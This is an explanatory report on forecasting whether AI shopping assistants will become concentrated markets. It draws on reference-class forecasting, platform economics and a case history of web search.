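# Forecasting market concentration among AI agents from search, mobile, app stores and cloud

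## What is being forecast, and how a reference class is used

An assistant agent is an AI system that acts for a user across other firms' services, for example by searching, comparing, booking or buying. When people hand these tasks to an assistant, its maker gains a position between them and the businesses that want to reach them, called agent intermediation. Search engines and app stores are similar, older intermediaries, and in both cases a few firms came to hold most of the market. Regulators, investors and rival companies would like to know early whether the same will happen with assistants, and they usually argue from those older cases. The strength of that argument depends on exactly what they are forecasting and how they use past cases to predict it.

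The forecast concerns a market that is still forming, because most people do not yet let an assistant spend their money. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54 percent of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 percent trusted it to handle transactions for them.

### One purchase and the firms behind it

Suppose a subscriber in the United States asks a "dot", OpenAI's name for its always-on agent, to buy running shoes for under $100. The subscriber can reach the dot through ChatGPT, text message, or the workplace apps Slack and Teams. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, each dot ran on the model GPT-6 Astra and had its own computer in the cloud. OpenAI therefore made both the assistant and the model it ran on.

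The dot finds the shoes on a shop's website. To pay, it uses ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the steps. The subscriber reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with Face ID or a fingerprint scan, which also involves the maker of the phone or laptop. The card network then creates a stand-in for the card number, called a token, that has a separate expiry date and security code. The real card is charged, but neither the dot nor the shop receives its number.

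The shop has work to do as well. OpenAI asks sites to set their firewalls to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). The shop's fraud-detection supplier, perhaps Forter or Riskified, must not flag the dot's purchase as fraud, and a payment provider such as Stripe or Adyen must process the charge. The shop then ships the shoes and handles any return. Sellers can also refuse purchases by agents. Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform, as Constantin noted, and United Airlines announced in the week of the launch that it would block them from booking tickets.

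A year earlier, purchases took a different route. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) introduced Instant Checkout, which ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard that OpenAI developed with Stripe. ChatGPT sent the order to the seller's system, and if the seller accepted, it charged the customer through its existing payment provider and shipped the goods. Sellers paid OpenAI a small fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI "quickly pivoted away" from that feature, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), and for now it takes no cut of Wallet purchases. Both the chain of firms and the point at which money changes hands shifted in little more than a year, so any forecast that assumes today's arrangement calls for caution.

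### Assistants, models and sellers

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The shoe purchase involves several markets, and people who warn that "AI is concentrating" do not always say which one they mean.

Who controls agent intermediation depends on how users' errands divide among ChatGPT, its rivals, and whatever assistants shops, banks or phone makers may offer. The market for the underlying models is separate. *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, placed agents downstream of models and listed what a firm needs to offer an agent: access to a generative model, high-quality data, and inference capacity, meaning the computing power to run the model. A firm can therefore offer an agent without owning a model. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, distinguished companies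 that build their own models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, from companies that adapt someone else's, such as Decagon, Harvey and Sierra. The economics of the two markets differ sharply because training a model takes a large fixed outlay, while the costs of running an agent mostly rise with use.

Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether the successful assistants will be the ones with their own models. If owning the model proves essential, they expect concentration among agent makers to mirror the concentration already seen among model makers. If it does not, the two levels of concentration can differ. For example, hundreds of assistants could run on two models, or one dominant assistant could send each request to whichever of ten models suits it best.

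Concentration among the sellers that assistants pick is a separate measure. A monopoly assistant might spread its orders over thousands of shops, while ten competing assistants might all favour the same brand. Seller concentration depends heavily on ranking rules. For Instant Checkout, OpenAI promised to rank results by relevance alone, with no preference for products that supported the feature. But where several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT took into account availability, price, quality, whether the shop was the primary seller, and whether it had Instant Checkout enabled. Such a rule can move sales from one shop to another without changing the assistant's market share.

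### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the concentration ratio, the combined market share of the largest firms, often the top three. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares of every firm in the market. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero.

In an invented market of six assistants with shares of 50, 25, 10, 5, 5 and 5 percent, the top three hold 85 percent. The HHI is 2,500 + 625 + 100 + 25 + 25 + 25 = 3,300. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about three. The table compares this market with two other invented ones that have the same concentration ratio.

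| Shares (percent) | Top three (percent) | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 25, 5, 5, 5 | 85 | 2,500 | 4.0 |
| 50, 25, 10, 5, 5, 5 | 85 | 3,300 | 3.0 |
| 75, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 85 | 5,750 | 1.7 |

A forecast that "three firms will hold 85 percent" would be correct in all three markets, even though the first has three strong rivals and the last has one dominant firm. The French authority found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 percent of the global market for AI agents in May 2026, but that combined figure likewise doesn't show how the share was divided among them.

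The best-known thresholds come from American law. Under the Merger Guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023, the agencies presume a merger illegal if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. The 2010 version set those thresholds at 2,500 and 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The 2023 version also added a presumption against mergers that raise the HHI by more than 100 points and leave the merged firm with a market share above 30 percent, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *US Antitrust Agencies Issue Final Merger Guidelines*.

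When firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² replaces a² + b². In the invented market with an index of 3,300, a merger of the 25 percent and 10 percent firms adds 500 points and creates a firm with 35 percent, which meets both tests. A merger of two 5 percent firms adds only 50 points and meets neither test, even though the index is already far above 1,800.

These thresholds survived the change of administration in Washington, with both agencies announcing in 2025 that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson reasoned that guidelines "work best when there's some stability" (quoted in Wohlleben 2025, *The Structural Presumption*). He also left room for later revision, according to the law firm Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines*. The thresholds apply to mergers, so they serve only as a benchmark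 for assistants. The guidelines set no limit on a firm that reaches 75 percent by attracting users.

### What moves the shares

A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, either directly, as with a messaging service, or because more sellers or developers join. For example, shops have more reason to open their checkouts to an AI assistant as more shoppers use it. If the effect is strong enough, the market may tip, meaning that one platform comes to dominate once it gains a lead.

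Data feedback is a loop in which use produces data that improves the product, and the better product attracts more use. Personalisation is different. OpenAI advertises that a dot learns its user's preferences and standards over time, but that knowledge may not improve the product for anyone else. Personalisation affects competition mainly by creating a switching cost, which is the effort, money or lost data involved in changing platforms.

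A default is the option a user gets without choosing. On a phone, the default assistant is the one that opens when the owner presses the assistant button. OpenAI turns on dots by default for customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

Multi-homing, the use of several competing platforms at once, generally works against tipping and complicates measurement. If half of one assistant's users also have a second assistant, shares of users add up to more than 100 percent and the HHI is no longer meaningful. The forecaster then needs a unit that belongs to only one firm, such as a purchase or a minute of use, and the choice of unit may change the ranking of firms.

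### Forecasting from a reference class

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky worked out the basic method in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. They distinguished two kinds of information. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information concerns the outcomes of similar cases, such as how novels generally sell. They found that people rely heavily on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable. Their remedy was to treat the problem as one of many similar ones, an approach now known as reference-class forecasting.

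They proposed five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, the set of past cases against which to compare the new one, and then finds the distribution of outcomes in it, or at least the average and the spread. Next comes an intuitive estimate from what is known about the particular case. The fourth step is to judge how well that kind of knowledge predicts outcomes, as a correlation r between 0 (worthless) and 1 (perfect). Finally the forecaster pulls the intuitive estimate back toward the class average:

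corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. The publisher believes they could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert that proportion to a rough correlation by doubling it and subtracting one, which gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

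The same r determines how wide the range around the forecast should be. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case is √(1 − r²) times the range for the whole class. With r at 0.4, that is 92 percent, so moderately useful knowledge of a case narrows the range by only 8 percent. Unaided experts give ranges that are too narrow. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, when people gave ranges they were 98 percent sure of, the truth typically fell outside them more than a quarter of the time.

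One of their examples, which is close to the present subject, was how someone in 1977 might forecast England's share in 2000 of the world market for personalised urban transport systems, a market that did not yet exist. They suggested starting from England's current shares across different technologies, adjusting for the trend in its trade, and then asking how transport might compare with the rest. The past cases can involve different products, provided that the quantity is comparable across them. For assistants, this favours asking "what share will the largest firm hold five years after launch?" over "how many people will use ChatGPT?", because the first question can also be answered for search engines and phone systems.

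An expert may object that corrected forecasts stay close to the average and will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky agreed, but replied that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others exceptional. Their reply also applies to the claim that AI is unlike everything before it. That claim may be right, but people have said the same of many technologies. Kahneman and Tversky offered their steps as suggestions for better practice and had not tested them systematically. The evidence on how well forecasts by analogy perform came from other sources.

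A related procedure, structured analogies, suits situations with only a few past cases. Experts list the cases they know, rate how similar each is to the new one, and derive a forecast from the outcomes.

### The reference class problem and the four precedents

The forecast depends on the choice of reference class. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class, and every case belongs to many classes with different base rates. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. In Kahneman and Tversky's book example, the publisher could compare the manuscript with other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. The broadest class gives the best statistics but may be too mixed for the publisher to learn much about this book from it. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but the new one could fall outside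 anything the author has done so far. Kahneman and Tversky leaned toward books on the same topic, as a matter of judgment.

The market for assistants is at least as hard to place. It fits with consumer internet services that connect buyers and sellers, software subscriptions that people can cancel at a month's notice, and products that need other companies' permission to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest firm's final share averaged 70 percent in one class and 35 percent in another. An expert on the AI industry guesses 80 percent for assistants, and such guesses correlate with outcomes at 0.3. The forecast is then 73 percent using the first class and 48.5 percent using the second. If the correlation were 0.9, the forecasts would be 79 and 75.5 percent. The choice of class therefore matters most when little else is known, as is usual in a young market.

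The usual precedents are web search, mobile operating systems, app stores and cloud computing. All four are recent and well documented, and a few firms came to lead each one. Several of those firms, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, are now active in AI agents. Each precedent also resembles agent intermediation in some respect. A search engine ranks businesses in response to a request. The maker of a mobile operating system sets defaults and decides what other companies' software may do on the phone. The owner of an app store decides which sellers to admit and can charge them. The Autorité de la concurrence described AI agents similarly, as entry points to the internet that are becoming platforms where users can reach other firms' services without leaving.

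Cloud computing fits less well. Its customers are mostly businesses renting computing capacity, so it is better evidence about the market for models than the market for assistants. The other three cases are not fully separate, since Apple and Google each run both a mobile operating system and the main app store on it. That leaves a very small class, and Kahneman and Tversky warned that sparse data cannot give reliable estimates of extreme outcomes. The class may also be skewed, because they noted that experts tend to recall surprising or memorable cases, and markets that a famous company came to dominate are easier to remember than markets that stayed divided. To choose a class on better grounds than familiarity, a forecaster needs to know which features of a market cause it to concentrate.

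## Economic theory: what makes a platform market concentrate

Economists attribute concentration in platform markets to a few features, including how much users benefit from each other's presence and how much their tastes differ. A model with two platforms shows how these features interact, and why the same modest advantage in quality can give a firm 60 percent of one market and all of another.

### Two platforms at equal prices

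Suppose two assistants, A and B, charge the same price and each user picks one. Three numbers then determine each assistant's share of users.

The strength of taste, t, reflects how much users disagree about which assistant suits them. Users are spread evenly along a line one unit long, known as a Hotelling line, with A at the left end and B at the right. A user at distance x from A loses t × x in value by choosing A, and t × (1 − x) by choosing B. The strength of the network effect, a, is the value to a user of having everyone else on the same platform, so a platform with half the users adds a/2 in value for each of them. A is better than B by an amount d that all users agree on, perhaps because it makes fewer booking errors. Wesleyan University's *ECON 321, Class 19* gives students a version of this model in which a equals 1, d equals zero and the two firms choose their prices.

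To find A's share, look for the user who is indifferent between the two assistants. Everyone to that user's left chooses A, so the user's position on the line is also A's share, n. For this user the value of A equals the value of B:

d − t × n + a × n = −t × (1 − n) + a × (1 − n)

The left side adds up A's quality advantage, the loss from an imperfect fit and the gain from A's other users. The right side does the same for B, which has no quality advantage. Solving for n gives

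n = 1/2 + d / (2(t − a))

If the platforms are equally good, d is zero and each gets half the users. If one is better, it gets more than half, and its share grows as a approaches t. With t = 1 and d = 0.2, A gets 60 percent of users when a is 0, 70 percent when a is 0.5, and 100 percent when a is 0.8. The corresponding HHI values are 5,200, 5,800 and 10,000.

A's quality advantage alone raises its share 10 points above an even split. The larger user base then makes A more attractive, which brings in more users, and each round of this adds a/t times the gain from the round before. When a is 0.5, that ratio is 0.5, and the gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on add up to 20 points. When a is 0.8, the ratio is 0.8, and the gains of 10, 8, 6.4 and so on add up to 50 points, which gives A the whole market. Once a reaches t, the gains no longer shrink from round to round, and the market tips however small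 the initial advantage was.

With the same t and d, the worse platform, B, can take the whole market once the strength of the network effect, a, exceeds 1.2. At a = 1.5, everyone ends up on A if users expect its share to be above 30 percent, and on B if they expect it to be below that. The market for video recorders may also have been one that could have gone either way. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of this literature, recounts that the market generally tipped to the VHS format, although one account from 1991 had its rival Betamax winning in Mexico.

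Customers' expectations matter most where network effects are strong, and a firm with a good reputation can profit from those expectations without having to earn that reputation again. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) gives the example of a firm such as Microsoft. If everyone believes the firm could win back the market after losing one group of customers, each customer rationally chooses it, even if it never offers the best quality or a low price.

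Equal prices are a strong assumption. If the two firms have no running costs and each sets one price before users choose, A uses part of its advantage to charge more. Its share becomes 1/2 + d/(6(t − a)), which is about 57 percent at a = 0.5, compared with 70 percent at equal prices. Over a longer period, in the models that Farrell and Klemperer review, an impatient leader raises its price and loses share, while a patient one keeps its price low and extends its lead. The equal-price case fits services that cost the user nothing, and Shahidi and colleagues think agents may end up free to the user, paid for by advertising or bundled with phones and deliveries. Price competition would then do little to limit the leader's share.

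### Buyers, sellers and the use of several platforms

Shoppers care which shops their assistant can buy from, but have little reason to care how many other shoppers use it. Shops care how many shoppers it brings. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) reduces this kind of market to its simplest form, drawing on earlier models by Rochet and Tirole, Caillaud and Jullien, and Armstrong. Buyers and sellers each choose one of two platforms, and each side cares only about how many members of the other side use a platform. An even split is possible but fragile. If slightly more buyers choose one platform, sellers strictly prefer it, so the only robust outcomes are the two in which everyone uses the same platform.

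That result leaves out taste, fees and the use of more than one platform (multi-homing), each of which can keep a real market from tipping. *The Economics of Platforms* (Jullien and Sand-Zantman, 2020), a guide to the theory for competition authorities, identifies multi-homing, differences between platforms, users' beliefs and the way markets develop over time as factors that allow competition.

Multi-homing lets customers adopt a new platform without abandoning the old one. In the early American telephone industry, the dominant Bell system refused to connect calls with small independent companies, so some customers subscribed to both. Early DVD players, like laser disc players, could not record. That limitation had contributed to the laser disc's failure, but many households were willing to own a DVD player alongside a video recorder. Farrell and Klemperer cite the telephone and DVD examples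 as cases where multi-homing weakened a network effect.

Sellers can also multi-home. If every shop is open to both A and B, the more popular assistant has no extra shops to offer, and the part of a that comes from shops falls to zero. In the numerical example, A's share drops back to 60 percent.

Tipping is less likely when sellers join several platforms, but the sellers can end up worse off. Armstrong and Wright (2007), in *Two-sided markets, competitive bottlenecks and exclusive contracts*, study platforms that look alike to sellers but different to buyers. The platforms do not compete directly for sellers. They subsidise buyers to join, and sellers then sign up to several platforms to reach the different buyers on each. The sellers keep none of the gains from trade. This is called a competitive bottleneck because each platform controls the only route to its own users.

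For assistants, the bottleneck weakens the link between market share and market power. Five assistants with 20 percent each would have an HHI of 2,000, far below that of most two-firm markets. But if each shopper used only one assistant, a shop that refused an assistant's terms would lose access to a fifth of all shoppers. The bottleneck eases if shoppers move easily among assistants, so how much users multi-home is one of the more valuable things to learn from usage data.

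### Switching costs, fixed costs and data

Switching costs tend to preserve existing market shares. Take the market without network effects, in which A is better by 0.2 and has 60 percent of users, and suppose B improves until it is better than A by 0.2. If switching is free, A falls to 40 percent. With a switching cost of 0.2 per user, A falls only to 50 percent, and with a cost of 0.4 nobody moves. New users don't have to switch, so they split 40 to 60 in B's favour whatever the switching cost. A leader's position is therefore less secure while most of its future customers have yet to choose, as is still true of assistants that spend money.

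Switching costs can help small rivals. A firm with many locked-in customers gains more by charging them a high price than by cutting its price to win new ones. If it has to charge everyone the same price, a newcomer can undercut it and win the new customers. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect, and it makes large market shares shrink and small ones grow. The effect does not help a rival that needs the leader's existing customers to reach a workable size. According to Farrell and Klemperer, entry is hard at any scale in a market with both switching costs and network effects, because switching costs deter large-scale entry and network effects deter entrants that start small and grow gradually.

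Fixed costs also limit the number of firms. A growing market usually has room for more competitors, but the economist John Sutton showed why it can fail to add them when firms compete by spending on research or advertising. Consider a hypothetical industry that earns $10 billion a year above its running costs, where each firm must spend $1 billion a year on development. At most ten firms can survive. If the industry grows fourfold and development costs stay the same, there is room for forty. But if the larger market leads rivals to raise their budgets until each firm must spend $4 billion a year to stay competitive, there is still room for only ten.

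This kind of escalation is most plausible in model training, and it would carry over to assistants only if they had to run on their makers' own models. It would also have to remain worthwhile, and Shahidi and colleagues doubt that the returns to a better agent rise indefinitely. If an assistant already books the right flight at the right price, a rival with more money can do little to improve on it.

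Data feedback, or learning across users, adds to *a*. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish it from learning about a single user, which belongs with switching costs.

The case for a strong data effect has weakened somewhat. The law professors Agranat and Gal (2025) point out in *Fueling Concentration* that data cost almost nothing to copy, that entrants can use public data or buy from traders, and that some data soon go out of date. They also cite evidence that the gains from more data become negligible beyond a certain point. If so, data feedback holds back small firms but gives large firms no advantage over one another. Data would not tip a market in which four assistants had all passed that point, although a fifth might struggle to get started. Researchers have measured how much data it takes to reach that point in web search.

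### The dispute over lock-in

Some economists think this literature exaggerates. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis are the best-known critics, and much of the debate has been about the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985, the economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY became dominant through small accidents, such as a very good typist who happened to use it winning a contest, and that it survived even though the later Dvorak layout was better. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that the evidence for Dvorak was mixed or weak and that QWERTY had won against vigorous competition. They made a similar case about software, finding that quality explained most products' success.

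Farrell and Klemperer answer with a calculation about people who have not yet learned to type, and so have no old habits to give up. If typists spend a fifth of their working time typing and QWERTY slows them by 5 percent, new typists who still choose QWERTY must value its network effect at one percent of their earnings or more. Liebowitz and Margolis would dispute the 5 percent. Farrell and Klemperer reply that if network effects hardly mattered, the choices of new typists would imply that QWERTY and its minor variants were remarkably close to ideal for many languages and over more than a century, which they find hard to believe. Klemperer describes the view that network effects are generally insignificant as "probably a minority one".

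In a related objection, David Evans and Richard Schmalensee argue that network effects also work in reverse. When a platform loses users, it becomes less valuable to those who remain, and it can decline as fast as it grew.

The two-platform model suggests when this is right. With t = 1 and a = 0.5, A holds 70 percent of the market when it is better than B by 0.2. If B becomes better by the same amount, A's share falls 40 points to 30 percent, compared with a fall of 20 points without network effects. Here the network effect makes the leader's position less stable. But with a = 1.5 and all users on B, A attracts nobody until it is better by more than 0.5. Farrell and Klemperer similarly conclude that firms competing against a rival everyone expects to win gain little from ordinary innovation and have strong incentives only for breakthroughs.

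The critics' argument is strong where a is below t, so the dispute is largely about how often a exceeds t. The QWERTY calculation sets a minimum for the value of one network effect, but it doesn't show how that value compares with differences in taste. Nobody has yet measured either number for assistants well enough to settle the dispute, so a forecaster has to reason from what agents do.

### Pooled bargaining power

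Agranat and Gal are mainly concerned about a network effect that does not depend on data. Shoppers who let an assistant buy for them also let it decide when to switch sellers. An assistant that buys for many people can threaten to move all of their business at once, so it gets better terms from sellers. Those terms attract more users, and the larger user base gives the assistant more bargaining power in the next negotiation.

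Their example is the retailer Target. An assistant that represents 25 percent of Target's buyers is well below the share at which competition law usually treats a firm as dominant, but Target may still make concessions to avoid losing so many sales. An assistant can also combine its bargaining power across products. It might represent 20 percent of flashlight buyers, 15 percent of tomato buyers and 10 percent of mug buyers, none of them an alarming share, and use all three groups in one negotiation with a shop that sells all three products.

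Agranat and Gal draw on network science to predict that new users will tend to join the assistant that already has the most users, a pattern called preferential attachment, and that existing users may switch to it too. Over time, they expect a few assistants to become hubs and their rivals to fall behind. This part of their argument is an analogy, and they don't estimate how strong the attraction would be.

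In the two-platform model, the split of the market depends on how much households spend through their assistants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant's discount rises in proportion to its share and would reach 5 percent if it served everyone. For a household that spends $2,000 a year through its assistant, a is $100. Let t be $150 and let A be better by $20. A would have 57 percent of households without the discount, and has 70 percent with it. If spending per household rises to $2,600, a becomes $130 and A takes the whole market. A market could therefore look competitive while people delegate only small purchases, then tip as they delegate more.

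The loop depends on three conditions. Shops must give larger assistants better terms, when they could instead offer everyone the same terms or refuse agents altogether, as Amazon has done. The assistant must be free to choose where to buy, which it isn't when its user has asked for a particular shoe from a particular shop. And it must pass the savings on. Agranat and Gal themselves worry that assistants will keep the gains, especially once they are dominant, but an assistant that keeps them gives shoppers no reason to join. The loop is most plausible if an assistant passes savings on while it is growing and keeps more of them later. Farrell and Klemperer describe the same pattern in other markets with lock-in and call it bargain-then-ripoff pricing.

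### Translation between services

Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, expect agents built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to weaken network effects. Walled gardens are services that keep users by making it hard to take data or contacts elsewhere. Connecting two such services used to require engineers to write and maintain special software, and a service with many locked-in users had little reason to cooperate.

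According to Marro and Torr, agents change this in two ways. Agents can match the fields in one service's data to those in another's and write the code that connects them. When a service offers no formal connection, they can operate its website as a person would. On WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, the best score rose from about 9 percent in 2023 to 71.6 percent in January 2026, compared with 78 percent for humans. If agents can reach any service that people can, users can move between services or use several at once without losing their data.

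In the model, interoperability lowers switching costs and makes multi-homing easier. It can also spread the network effect across platforms. *From Centrality Discounts to Centrality Premia* (2026), a theoretical study of competing social networks, represents interoperability by a number θ between 0 and 1. At 0, users gain nothing from people on the other platform, and at 1 they gain as much from them as from people on their own. In the two-platform example, a becomes a × (1 − θ). When a is 0.8 and θ is 0, A has the whole market. A's share falls to 67 percent when θ is one half, and to 60 percent when θ is 1, which is the share it would have based on quality alone.

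The arguments of Marro and Torr and of Agranat and Gal mostly concern different markets, so they conflict less than they seem to. Translation weakens the hold of the services that an agent deals with, such as shops and social networks, while pooled bargaining strengthens the agent itself. Online shops could therefore lose their hold on customers while one assistant gains it. Marro and Torr cite Agranat and Gal and concede that lock-in may simply move to the model and the agent.

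Translation would reduce concentration among assistants only if it also worked between them. An assistant holds years of a user's requests, preferences and permissions, and a user who switches has to transfer these or start again. In principle, a new assistant could rebuild this profile by querying the old one, but the old one's maker has a commercial reason to make that difficult.

### Open and closed arrangements

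*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which consumers have assistant agents that deal with businesses' service agents. It distinguishes whether these agents can talk to one another from whether their owners let them. Communication is unscripted if two agents can negotiate in ordinary language without a fixed form, which is a technical achievement. It is unrestricted if any assistant may approach any business, which depends on the firms in control.

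Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft Research describe two possible outcomes. In an open "web of agents", assistants are like browsers and service agents are like websites, and anyone can connect to anyone. In "agentic walled gardens", a few firms provide free assistants and decide which businesses they may deal with, much as app stores do now. Meta had already taken a step toward a walled garden in March 2025, when it gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free service agents that only users of its own platforms could reach.

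Under the open arrangement, all assistants reach the same shops, so the part of a that comes from shops is close to zero. Rothschild and colleagues expect low switching costs to bring fierce competition between intermediaries. With walled gardens, each assistant has its own shops, so a stays high and the largest garden attracts both shops and users. Even on an open web, assistants would still need help finding and ranking millions of businesses, and Rothschild and colleagues allow that a few firms could dominate this discovery layer. They also expect reliable human feedback on products to become scarce and valuable, which would give services with many early users a data advantage.

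Shahidi and colleagues describe the shopper's choice between two kinds of agent. A "bring-your-own" agent belongs to the user and carries the same preferences from Walmart to Amazon. A "bowling-shoe" agent comes with the marketplace, like rented shoes at a bowling alley. It needs little setup and has access to data and tools that outsiders lack, but it may steer the user towards the marketplace's interests and is hard to take elsewhere.

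Access rules that reduce concentration among marketplaces could increase it among assistants. If every marketplace requires shoppers to use its own agent, a shopper will use several, and perhaps no single assistant will hold a large share of all purchases. Concentration among assistants would then follow concentration among marketplaces. If shoppers can bring their own agents, marketplaces have less hold over them, but one general assistant can serve a person everywhere, with one memory and one payment method. This is convenient for the shopper, and it is also where Agranat and Gal's cross-product bargaining would be strongest.

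Firms choose how compatible to make their products with rivals' products, and their preferences change as they grow. A small firm gains more from compatibility than a large one because it gets access to the large firm's users. Farrell and Klemperer cite the word processor WordPerfect, whose maker sought compatibility with WordStar when WordStar was dominant and later resisted compatibility with its own challengers. An assistant maker's support for open standards today is therefore weak evidence of what it will do if it becomes dominant.

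In *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, Shahidi told LaMontagne that both worlds were technically feasible, and that the outcome would depend on what firms built, what access they granted and which kinds of access regulators protected. Shahidi also said the outcome would be hard to reverse "once defaults are set". If that is right, a and θ depend partly on policy, and forecasting concentration involves predicting decisions that firms and regulators have yet to make.

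The table sets out the direction in which each feature pushes and the evidence that would show it at work among agents.

| Feature | Predicted effect on concentration among assistants | Evidence that it holds for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Strong network effect (high a) | Raises it; the market tips once a reaches t | An assistant gives its users better results because more people or shops use it |
| Differing tastes (high t) | Lowers it | Groups of users keep preferring different assistants of similar price and quality |
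| Multi-homing by users | Lowers it | The same people divide similar errands among several assistants |
| Multi-homing by sellers only | Makes tipping less likely, but gives each assistant power over sellers | Shops connect to all the main assistants and pay each one, while most shoppers use one |
| Switching costs | Preserve existing shares and deter large-scale entry | Users stay put after a clearly better assistant appears, while new users choose the better one |
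| Fixed costs that rise with market size | Keep the number of firms small as the market grows | Development budgets grow in step with revenue, and assistants without their own model fall behind |
| Data feedback | Raises it until the gains from more data fade | Use by some people improves the assistant for others, even at the scale of the largest firms |
| Pooled bargaining power | Raises it | Larger assistants get lower prices from the same shop and pass them on |
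| Translation between services | Lowers it among shops and other services; among assistants, only if users' histories can move too | Agents work on services that have not cooperated, and users carry their preferences to a new assistant |
| Marketplaces that admit only their own agents | Ties each assistant's share to its marketplace's share | Marketplaces block or slow outside agents, and shoppers accept the agent provided |

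## Case history: web search

In the late 1990s, people could choose among AltaVista, Yahoo, Excite, Lycos, Infoseek and several other search engines, and they had good reason to use more than one. Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles estimated in *Nature* in 1999 that no engine covered more than about 16 percent of the public web, and that eleven engines together covered only 42 percent. Google, founded in 1998, was good enough for most people to use alone. By 2010 it handled about 90 percent of searches worldwide, and its share is about the same today.

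### Shares since the 1990s

Early audience figures don't give market shares because they counted visitors to each site, and many people visited several. Shares can be calculated from later counts of searches. In July 2005, according to the measurement firm comScore, Google led with 36.5 percent of searches in the United States, followed by Yahoo with 30.5 percent and Microsoft's MSN with 15.5 percent. A federal court later put Google's US share at 80 percent in 2009 and nearly 90 percent in 2020, when Microsoft's Bing had roughly 6 percent.

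The longest worldwide series on search market share comes from StatCounter, which counts the visits that search engines send to a large sample of websites. Google's yearly average share stayed between 89.81 and 92.63 percent from 2010 to 2026, according to mpgone's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026). From January to September 2026, Google averaged 90.42 percent and Bing 4.85 percent. Voronoi (2025) noted that Google averaged 89.6 percent in the last quarter of 2024, its first sustained spell below 90 percent since 2015.

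Other measures give lower figures. For *Market or Markets?*, Hu, Gleason and colleagues (2024) recorded the browsing of 926 US residents from August to December 2020 and found that Google received 71.8 percent of their general searches. The study's software ran in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, whereas the court's figure for the same year included phones, where Google's share was almost 95 percent.

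| Period | Market and source | Google (percent) | Nearest rival (percent) | Approximate HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | US, comScore | 36.5 | Yahoo, 30.5 | 2,500 or more |
| 2020 | US, all devices, federal court | nearly 90 | Bing, 6 | 8,000 |
| August–December 2020 | US browser panel, Hu and colleagues | 71.8 | Bing, 23.8 | 5,700 |
| January–September 2026 | Worldwide, StatCounter via mpgone | 90.4 | Bing, 4.9 | 8,200 |

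A forecaster in 2005 who predicted "about 70 percent by 2020" would have been right on one measure and 20 points too low on another. StatCounter's series also leaves out questions that people ask ChatGPT instead of a search engine, so Google's steady share since 2022 shows that it has held off other search engines, but not how much searching has moved elsewhere.

### Ranking, revenue and defaults

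Google's first advantage was better ranking. Its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, described the method in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). Many engines at the time relied heavily on the words in a page. Google also gave each page a score, PageRank, based on the links pointing to it. A page's score is divided equally among the pages it links to, so a link from an important page with few links counts for more than one from an obscure page with hundreds. Brin and Page reported that in November 1997 only one of the top four commercial engines listed itself in the first ten results for a search on its own name.

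This advantage depended almost not at all on how many people used Google. The links were on the public web, where any rival could collect them, and Google could rank pages well with very few users. Switching to Google was free and took a few seconds. Most of the established companies were focused on building portals, sites meant to keep visitors reading news and email. Excite turned down a chance to buy Google in 1999, reportedly for under $1 million. In 2000 Yahoo hired Google to supply its search results, which introduced Yahoo's users to a rival's product.

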